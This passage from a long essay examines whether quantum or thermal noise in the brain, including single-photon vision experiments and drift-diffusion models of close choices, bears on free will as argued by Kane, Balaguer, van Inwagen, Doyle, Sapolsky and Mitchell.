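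Brembs argues that some of the variation must start with quantum events, because quantum fluctuations do occur, but that there isn't enough data to measure how much. He also thinks his account holds whether the small disturbances are quantum or thermal. The source matters a great deal for adequate determinism, but the experiments on flies don't identify it.

### Seeing a single photon

Vision allows a more direct test, because physicists can prepare a quantum event and send it into the eye. A rod, the retinal cell that works in dim light, can respond to one photon. The photon changes the shape of one pigment molecule, and the cell amplifies the change into an electrical signal. The photon's energy is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly 90 times the typical thermal energy, so its effect can be distinguished from the effects of heat.

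*Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a person can notice a single photon. The experiment used a crystal that occasionally splits one photon into a pair. When a camera detected one member of the pair, the other had about a 20 per cent chance of reaching the participant's eye. Three men in their twenties sat in darkness for more than half an hour before each session. In every trial, they heard two beeps 0.8 seconds apart, said which one had come with light, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

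In 2,420 of the 30,767 trials, the camera registered exactly one photon. The men answered correctly in 51.6 per cent of these, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point (P = 0.0545, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). In the 242 trials where they gave the highest confidence rating, they were right 60 per cent of the time (P = 0.001).

A score this close to chance is to be expected, because many photons were lost on the way. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6 per cent of the selected trials produced a signal in the retina. Someone who noticed every signal and guessed the rest of the time would score 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5, or 53 per cent. The high-confidence result is stronger evidence, but it consists of about 145 correct answers where guessing would give 121. None of the three men had a statistically significant score on his own.

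The review *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, however, cites another experiment with a single-photon source, which concluded that people in the dark detected hardly any single-photon responses. The review suggests this may be because one of the two main pathways out of the retina filters out nearly all such responses, probably along with much of the retina's own noise. It is therefore uncertain whether people can see a single photon.

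Vision in very dim light illustrates how quantum events could affect behaviour. Experiments in the 1940s showed that people in the dark can report flashes of about five to seven photons. Suppose someone says "yes" whenever at least six pigment molecules absorb a photon, and a very dim flash causes six absorptions on average. If the absorptions are independent, the number varies from flash to flash, and the person says "yes" about 55 per cent of the time. On the standard account of quantum mechanics, nothing settles in advance which photons the eye absorbs, so the person's answer would be undetermined even if their brain were otherwise perfectly reliable.

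If one absorbed photon can decide which answer a person gives, either alone or after five others have arrived, then a warm nervous system can turn a microscopic quantum event into behaviour. That would refute any general argument that brains are too hot, wet or large to do so. Such an effect would also fit the drift-diffusion model, since a person in the dark has almost no other evidence and every trial is close to a tie.

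### Quantum inputs and quantum noise

A photon from outside the brain is an input to the decision, like the device the woman used to choose between the train and the bus, so it doesn't count against the narrower claim that quantum events inside the brain make no difference to decisions.

The eye's false alarms are harder to dismiss. Heat sometimes changes the shape of a pigment molecule in the dark, and the rod then responds as if it had absorbed a photon. Tinsley and colleagues include these events in their model of how people answer. If a false alarm decides an answer, the cause is a molecule inside the person, and if thermal motion has a quantum origin, its timing may well be undetermined. But this happens in the retina, before the person has begun to weigh anything. Rods are also unusually good amplifiers, presumably because animals that could see in dim light had an advantage. We have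 no similar reason to expect the parts of the brain that compare job offers to respond so strongly to one molecule.

No behavioural study has traced a choice to an undetermined event inside the brain. To do that, researchers would have to record the event and show that the brain's earlier state hadn't determined it. They would also have to show that the person would otherwise have chosen differently, and nobody can return a brain to an earlier state to test this.

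A more practical experiment would measure how often one spike changes a close choice. Researchers could add a single spike in randomly selected trials while an animal chose between two equally good options, and compare its choices with those in the other trials. They would need about 39,000 trials with the spike and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 51 per cent in the share of one option.

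## What undetermined choices would mean for free will

If researchers ran those 78,000 trials, found that one extra spike can reverse a close choice, and traced some extra spikes to quantum chance, adequate determinism would be false for close choices. Philosophers would still disagree about whether anyone was freer as a result, because they disagree about what free will requires.

### What each position needs from physics

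Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. In *Determinism and Its Relevance to the Free-Will Question* (2015), Balaguer uses David Hume's 1748 version, in which a free person can do what they choose and choose what they want. A woman who orders chocolate ice cream because she wants it is free in this sense, even if the Big Bang and the laws of nature determined what she would want. Many later compatibilists require more, such as an ability to respond to reasons, but they agree that she can be free even if she couldn't have chosen differently in exactly the same circumstances. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compatibilists consider it irrelevant to freedom whether decisions are determined.

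Incompatibilists think that people can't have free will if determinism is true, because their choices would then follow from the laws of nature and events before their birth, and nobody controls either. Libertarians, in this non-political sense, are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, so they think that some choices are undetermined.

Other philosophers think that we lack free will whether or not our choices are determined, because a choice that happens by chance is no more up to us than one that earlier events made inevitable. Zamora Bonilla (2025), in *The place of choice and norms in a world of inevitable events*, argues that our choices couldn't have been different, given everything that didn't depend on us. He counts random events among the things that don't depend on us, so on his view this is true whether or not quantum chance affects our decisions.

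On a compatibilist view, free will requires the brain to be fairly reliable, but it doesn't require chance. If noise made someone act against their best reasons a third of the time, they would have less control over what they did. In the drift-diffusion model, noise rarely changes the outcome when a person has a clear preference, so compatibilists have little reason to worry even if adequate determinism fails for choices between nearly equal options.

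Libertarian free will requires real chance that affects the choice. Sensitivity to small disturbances isn't enough, because a brain could be just as sensitive if Bohm's deterministic theory of quantum mechanics is correct.

### If adequate determinism is true

Compatibilists think that people would be no less free if adequate determinism were true. Hawking's effective theory treats people as free because nobody can calculate what they will do. The compatibilist position is stronger, because it holds that people would be free even if somebody could.

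Honderich thinks near-determinism threatens us as much as strict determinism because both take away origination, the power to start a course of action that earlier causes haven't settled. He rejects both compatibilism and incompatibilism because he thinks people have two ideas of freedom and only one of them conflicts with determinism. Losing origination still troubles him, and The Information Philosopher reports that he calls determinism a "black thing" and an "incubus". He seems right that a few exceptions wouldn't help. If determinism would make a thief unfree, a one-in-a-thousand chance that some stray molecule would have prevented the theft wouldn't make him free.

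Libertarian free will fails if every choice is nearly certain in advance. Showing that choices are nearly certain on average wouldn't refute either Balaguer's version or that of Robert Kane, the best-known libertarian of recent decades. Kane thinks a determined choice can be free if it comes from a character that the person helped to form through earlier, undetermined choices. A few dozen of these undetermined choices in a lifetime might be enough, so to refute Kane, a defender of adequate determinism has to show that it holds in the hardest decisions.

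### Rewinding the world

Suppose instead that some choices really could have gone either way. Peter van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, thinks this makes free will very hard to understand. He imagines Alice, who must either lie or tell the truth, and whose choice is undetermined. After she chooses, God repeatedly returns the universe to its exact state just before the choice and lets it run forward again.

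If adequate determinism were true, Alice would do the same thing in every or nearly every replay. But Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes a passage in which, counting the original choice, she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays, and told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after a thousand. These are typical results for an even chance, where the standard deviation is about 5 in 101 choices and 16 in 1,001. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone who watched the proportions settle near one half would conclude that the next replay was a matter of chance. Notes from the University of Notre Dame add that if it is random whether Alice lies on replay 5,087, it was random the first time too.

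Van Inwagen calls free will a mystery because he believes that it exists, that determinism would rule it out, and that chance seems to rule it out too.

This problem, known as the luck objection, can be stated without replays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a person who decides to steal, and a possible world, identical until the moment of decision, in which he decides not to. Nothing about him beforehand accounts for the difference, so it looks like luck. One reply is that there is a reason for either decision, because the thief's desire for money made stealing more likely and helped to cause it, while in the other world a desire to act rightly did the same for the opposite choice. But he had both desires in both worlds, so although his desire for money can explain why he stole, it is hard to see how it explains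 why he stole instead of refraining.

In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish the undetermined acts they call free from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would call free. The woman who used a photon to choose between the train and the bus illustrates the difficulty. She may have been free when she decided to consult the device, but the photon's behaviour at the mirror didn't add to her freedom. A libertarian has to explain why an ion channel in her brain would add to it if it settled the choice in the same way.

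### Kane's efforts of will

Kane answers that the chance occurs within something the person is trying to do. In his best-known example, which Doyle retells, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She has strong moral reasons to stop and strong career reasons to go on. Kane thinks she tries to resist temptation, and that the strength of her effort is indeterminate, as a particle's position can be. He compares her decision to a particle that may or may not get through a barrier. Beck and Eccles proposed that this process occurs at the synapse.

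People can be responsible for succeeding at something even if their success was undetermined. Kane describes a man who hits a glass tabletop to shatter it. If it breaks, he broke it, even if chance affected whether the blow was hard enough. This explains how the businesswoman could be responsible for stopping to help, since she was trying to do that, but not how she could be responsible for walking on. Kane therefore proposed that she makes two efforts at once, one towards each choice, so that whichever choice she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do.

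The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it seems irrational to try to make two choices that obviously exclude each other. This may be less serious than it sounds, because a brain could build up support for two options at the same time. The bigger problem is that Kane's theory was supposed to explain where freedom comes from, but it needs the businesswoman's efforts to be free already, just as the man is responsible for the broken glass only if he hit it freely. Kane replies that her earlier free choices shaped the character behind her efforts, but there were no earlier free choices when she made her first one.

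The philosopher Alfred Mele suggests that people need only be slightly responsible for their first free choices. A small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy surely deserves some credit, even if there was a chance until the last moment that he would take it. As he grows up, his choices shape the odds of his later ones, and his responsibility increases. This makes the problem smaller but doesn't explain why the boy's decision was up to him at all.

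Kane also denies that the replay makes sense. He says that if the strength of an effort is indeterminate, two efforts can't be exactly the same, so God can't restore the exact conditions. This is doubtful, because in standard quantum mechanics a particle without an exact position can still have an exact wave function, and two particles can have the same wave function and still behave differently.

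### Balaguer's torn decisions

Balaguer's theory doesn't need special efforts. In his example, Ralph feels torn between two options and just picks one. Balaguer calls the decision "wholly undetermined" if, at the moment of choice, the tied options are roughly equally probable given the complete state of the world and the laws of nature, and nothing else significantly influences which one Ralph picks. If so, Balaguer argues, Ralph is the author of the choice and controls it, because he made it consciously and for his own reasons, and nothing made him choose as he did.

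On this view, Ralph should choose each option in about half of the replays, because his reasons for each are equally strong. If he picked the same option in all of a hundred replays, we would suspect that something other than his conscious reasons was responsible, such as a subconscious state or "a random, non-mental event in his nervous system".

This is a good reply to the claim that a choice can't be Ralph's if it varies between replays, but it is less convincing as an account of control. Ralph does the choosing each time, but he can't make himself more likely to choose one option than the other. Balaguer accepts that some people want a stronger kind of control, in which the person causes the choice in a way that no combination of events could. He maintains that the weaker kind is still worth wanting.

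Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, addresses the objection that quantum events, not the person, settle which choice is made. Quantum events might occur first and then cause the decision, or they might be parts of the decision, which is itself a large event in the brain. Only the second possibility is compatible with his theory. He compares it to a baseball breaking a window. The ball's particles break the window, and so does the ball, because these are two descriptions of one event.

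Balaguer claims only that we have no good reason to deny that some torn decisions are undetermined in this way. In his 2009 paper, he considers progressively weaker deterministic theses, ending with the thesis that one option is overwhelmingly likely in every torn decision, and finds no good argument for any of them.

One argument Balaguer disputes is from Honderich, who claimed in 1988 that each type of mental event necessarily comes with some type of brain event, and that brain events result from ordinary causes. Balaguer replies that both claims could be true even if some ordinary causes only make their effects probable. Honderich also wrote that neuroscientists everywhere assume that causes necessitate their effects. But a standard textbook by Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott treats the release of neurotransmitter as a chance process. Dayan told Balaguer that, leaving aside philosophical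 debates about hidden variables, there are good thermal reasons to think that ion channels open and close truly at random.

Balaguer's position on near-ties is well supported. He acknowledges that a textbook's use of probabilities doesn't show that the chance is real, but it does undermine Honderich's appeal to neuroscience. If standard quantum mechanics is correct, the later estimates of how fast quantum uncertainty grows in water even give some reason to reject near-certainty for single synapses.

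### Whether the chance comes at the right moment

Chance somewhere in the course of a close decision isn't enough for Balaguer, because the odds have to be roughly even at the moment of choice. In the drift-diffusion model they don't stay even for long. If the evidence is exactly tied, a tally that has reached position x between bounds at a and −a will end at the upper bound with probability

P = (a + x)/(2a)

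At the start, x is zero and the probability is 50 per cent. The probability is 75 per cent when the tally is halfway to the upper bound and 95 per cent when it is nine-tenths of the way there. Even then, a decision that takes one second on average still needs about a fifth of a second, on average, to finish. So if the conscious thought "I'll go with chocolate" comes when the tally is close to the bound, the choice is nearly settled before the thought occurs.

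Balaguer says that decisions take time, so he could reply that the whole climb is the decision and that the chance events during it are parts of the choice. But many of those events would be failures of single synapses, happening while the person has no sense of having chosen anything. Balaguer treats a random, non-mental event in the nervous system as a rival explanation of what Ralph does, so it isn't clear why these failures should count as part of Ralph's conscious choice.

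In the click and clue tasks, most of the variability also came early, from taking in or interpreting the evidence. The button-pressing task doesn't settle whether the variability arises early, because the rival models place the noise at different times. Amplification also takes time, so if one extra spike needs about 400 milliseconds to change the brain's overall activity, as in Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation, a single event in the last few hundredths of a second would usually come too late to affect the choice.

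Kane's theory fits this evidence somewhat better, because the businesswoman's effort lasts as long as her conflict, and noise at any point during it could affect her choice. But the experiments used clicks, stripes and button presses. Nobody has recorded neurons during a decision like hers and shown that its outcome was still open.

### Chance first, then selection

Other philosophers and scientists think free will needs chance early in a decision. In a two-stage model, chance helps produce the options, and the person then selects one for reasons. Doyle traces the idea to the psychologist William James, who in 1880 compared new ideas to the spontaneous variations in Darwin's theory, and in 1884 defended chance in his lecture "The Dilemma of Determinism".

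James's example in that lecture fits the model less well than Doyle suggests. James imagined walking home by one of two streets, then being back at the door of the lecture hall with ten minutes erased and everything else the same, and taking the other street. Van Inwagen used the same kind of replay more than a century later. Both streets are options from the beginning, so the chance affects the choice itself.

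The biologist Martin Heisenberg, a son of Werner Heisenberg, proposed a similar model in 2009 and looked for its origins in simple organisms. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims forward when its flagella (rotating filaments) turn one way. When they turn the other way, it tumbles and ends up facing a random direction. It keeps going if its sensors detect more food ahead and tumbles again if they don't, so a reliable process selects the useful directions from those produced by chance.

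Doyle applies this pattern to human thought. Noise produces new ideas by varying and recombining memories. The person then judges these ideas by their own character and values, and can reject them all and think again. Only this second stage has to be adequately determined.

This makes adequate determinism a requirement for freedom rather than a threat to it. If noise determined which idea was chosen, or interfered between the decision and the movement of the person's arm, the action might not reflect what the person values. Daniel Dennett had been put off a model of this kind because a quantum event would have to occur at exactly the right time and place to help with a decision. Doyle avoids this difficulty by not relying on single events. He thinks noise is always present, and that the mind can suppress it or let it in.

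Some evidence supports the last claim. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* reports that people with depression or autism, whose behaviour is often unusually repetitive, can learn to vary it when rewarded for doing so. But the results of the click and clue tasks make Doyle's claim that selection filters out noise doubtful for close comparisons. He has an answer for real ties, because he accepts Kane's argument that the businesswoman can take responsibility whichever option she chooses.

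The luck objection also applies to which options occur to a person. Doyle suggests that the businesswoman might think of a third option, phoning for help and continuing to her meeting. Suppose this idea has a 30 per cent chance of occurring to her, and she is certain to act on it if it does. In 1,000 replays from just before the idea might occur to her, she phones in about 300. Whether she phones therefore depends on whether the idea happens to occur to her, even though her selection among the options is perfectly reliable.

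She can reduce the role of luck if she keeps thinking. After five independent attempts, the chance that the idea has occurred to her at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, and after ten it is 97 per cent. But more attempts also make the outcome less open. With enough of them she is practically certain to phone, and a compatibilist would say this is when she has the most control.

Mele, who developed a two-stage model in detail without fully committing himself to it, argues that people lose little if chance affects which of their beliefs come to mind, since they don't control this even if determinism is true. In return, nothing outside them settles their decision in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this should not satisfy an incompatibilist, because which beliefs come to mind isn't up to the person, and those beliefs may then determine the decision. Someone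 who thinks that is enough for freedom has little reason to reject compatibilism. Dennett thought his own version would work equally well with the fixed sequence of numbers that a computer produces to imitate randomness.

In *Doyle's Two-Stage Approach to Free Will*, Edwards finds the model biologically plausible because the immune system works in a similar way. The body makes about a billion B lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, every day. Enzymes cut and rearrange their genes almost at random, so each cell makes a different antibody. The cells whose antibodies bind to a microbe then multiply. This is good evidence that living things can use molecular chance. But nobody thinks the immune system has free will, and Edwards accepts that the model raises the question of who does the choosing.

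Tse gives chance a different role. In his 2013 book, he argues that neurons set criteria for future inputs by changing how strongly they will respond to particular signals. Suppose a man wants to find somewhere for dinner that is cheap, close and still open. His brain first sets these criteria. Partly random activity then brings various restaurants to mind, and he settles on the first that meets them. He could have settled on a different restaurant, but not an expensive one. Tse thinks this gives people control over their later thoughts without requiring a thought to cause itself. This is an appealing account of how people can direct their thinking without knowing the result in advance, but the control comes from the criteria, which a deterministic brain could also set. Chance explains only why the man thought of one suitable restaurant before another.

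### Sapolsky and Mitchell

In 2023 two biologists published books that drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Robert Sapolsky of Stanford University argued in *Determined* that nobody has free will. Kevin Mitchell of Trinity College Dublin, who later wrote *Reframing the Free Will Debate* with Henry Potter and George Ellis, argued in *Free Agents* that humans evolved to have it. Both accept that genes, hormones and upbringing shape people, that neurons are noisy, and that there is no soul separate from the brain. They debated in October 2024 (UC Davis Center for Mind and Brain, *Mitchell and Sapolsky Debate*, 2024) and again in print in July 2025, in a symposium on Sapolsky's book in the Spanish journal *Teorema*.

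Sapolsky's position in *Determined* is a version of adequate determinism. According to Mitchell's *Undetermined* (2025), Sapolsky accepts that quantum events are undetermined but thinks they cancel out or disappear under the brain's thermal noise. Mitchell replies that the thermal noise is itself enough to leave several outcomes open, and that the influences Sapolsky lists together don't guarantee one particular choice. He also argues that no brain could contain a ready-made rule for every situation. A judge can't find the right sentence by applying a formula to the facts, because someone has to decide how much each fact matters in that case. Mitchell thinks that people do this weighing whenever they face a new problem, and that deciding consists of it.

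This is a good description of deliberation, but it doesn't show that the outcome is open. A chess program evaluates positions its programmers never foresaw, yet every step can be deterministic. Mitchell goes further and says thinking could be deterministic only if the underlying physical processes were completely deterministic. That is false, because random changes at one level can produce a fixed pattern at a higher one, as in the four-state toy system. Whether brains do this depends on how far they average out or amplify random changes, and an argument about how complex our problems are can't settle it.

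In *In defense of our lives as biological machines*, Sapolsky (2025) answers that people deal with new situations by sorting them into categories, and that their biology and history determine which categories they use. He agrees with Balaguer that a single true torn decision would prove that free will exists, but thinks none can occur, because unconscious biological forces always favour one option. His examples include stress hormones that make people less willing to risk a new flavour of ice cream.

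Torn decisions in Balaguer's sense certainly occur, since he defines them by how they feel. Sapolsky needs to show that hidden influences make one option nearly certain, and a small bias doesn't do that. In the drift-diffusion model, a bias that starts the tally a tenth of the way towards chocolate raises the chance of choosing it from 50 to only 55 per cent. Balaguer allows for such cases and thinks people can be free to a degree in them. Sapolsky also criticises Balaguer for a sentence that Mitchell wrote, and wrongly calls a torn decision a "non-decisional action", Balaguer's term for things like the steps of a stroll.

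Sapolsky is more persuasive when he argues that randomness wouldn't give us free will. Like the luck objection, this argument doesn't depend on how noisy neurons are. He adds that the nervous system regulates much of its own randomness. He compares finding free will in that regulated randomness to calling a drama student free because the teacher has set an improvisation exercise.

Critics also dispute Sapolsky's definition of free will. Balaguer says Sapolsky argues against a freedom nobody believes in, where no event in history has influenced the choice. People say that they learned something from their mother and still chose of their own free will. A Polish paper, *Szczeliny determinacji* (2025), similarly calls Sapolsky's meaning of "free will" paradoxical. Sapolsky answers that he means only the events that made someone the person they are at that moment, not every event in history. He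 grants that people can do what they want, but objects that they didn't choose what to want and so don't deserve praise or blame for it.

Mitchell answers that people partly shape their own characters. They learn self-control, think about what sort of person they want to be, and practise. Sapolsky accepts that people change, but says their history determines who will manage it. He cites a 1974 experiment in which pigeons could peck a key for a little food at once or wait for more. About 95 per cent failed to wait. When the researcher added a second key that blocked the first, about 30 per cent of the pigeons learned to peck it, forcing themselves to wait. Sapolsky argues that even a pigeon can arrange its own self-control, and that whether it does so depends on a brain it didn't choose.

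A compatibilist could accept everything in this example and still say that a person who uses such methods has more control than one who doesn't. For free will, Sapolsky requires that people be responsible for having become able to use these methods, and quantum chance in the brain couldn't make them responsible for that.
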